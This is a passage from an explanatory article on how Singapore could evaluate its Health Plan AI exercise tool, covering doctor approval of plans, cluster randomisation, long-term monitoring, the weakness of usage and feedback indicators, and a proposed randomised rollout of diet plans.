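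Prior approval might lead to worse results in this trial even if reviewers were good at catching errors. If patients had to wait a week for a signature, some might lose interest and not exercise. Prior approval might also lead to better results if people took a plan more seriously because their doctor had approved it.

A doctor who reviews some patients' plans might start setting more careful goals for the others, which would make any difference between the groups harder to detect. The researchers could avoid this by randomising whole clinics, but patients at the same clinic tend to resemble each other, so each extra patient adds less information. With 50 patients per clinic and a slight correlation between them (0.01), the trial would need about 50% more patients than if it randomised them individually.

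Once the service had chosen a form of oversight, monitoring would have to last for years and include links to hospital records, so that it covered diseases as well as habits. The service should also repeat the silent test before each major update. Sweetch's manufacturer was free to update the app during the diabetes trial, so people in the app group may not all have used the same version.

### What Singapore plans to measure

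Synapxe's three announced indicators for Health Plan AI are usage, user feedback and safety compliance. Usage would show whether people open the tool, which is a weak guide to whether they exercise. Lalani and colleagues found that people who opened the diabetes app more often were more likely to lose weight, but not significantly more likely to meet the activity target.

User feedback can't replace a check on quality. Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between patients' opinions of a conversation and clinicians' ratings of it. The agencies have not defined safety compliance, and measuring it wouldn't show whether anyone became more active.

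A better measure would be activity itself. Singapore could ask a random sample of users to wear a wrist monitor for a week each month, as participants in the diabetes trial did. It would also need a comparison group, because people who choose to open an exercise tool may already be planning to exercise more.

Health Plan AI is already open to everyone eligible, so it is too late to withhold it from a random group. But the agencies may add diet plans later. They could first release those to a randomly chosen half of eligible users and compare the two halves after a year. If the ministry wanted to know whether a dietitian should approve each diet plan, it could also require approval for only a random selection of them.
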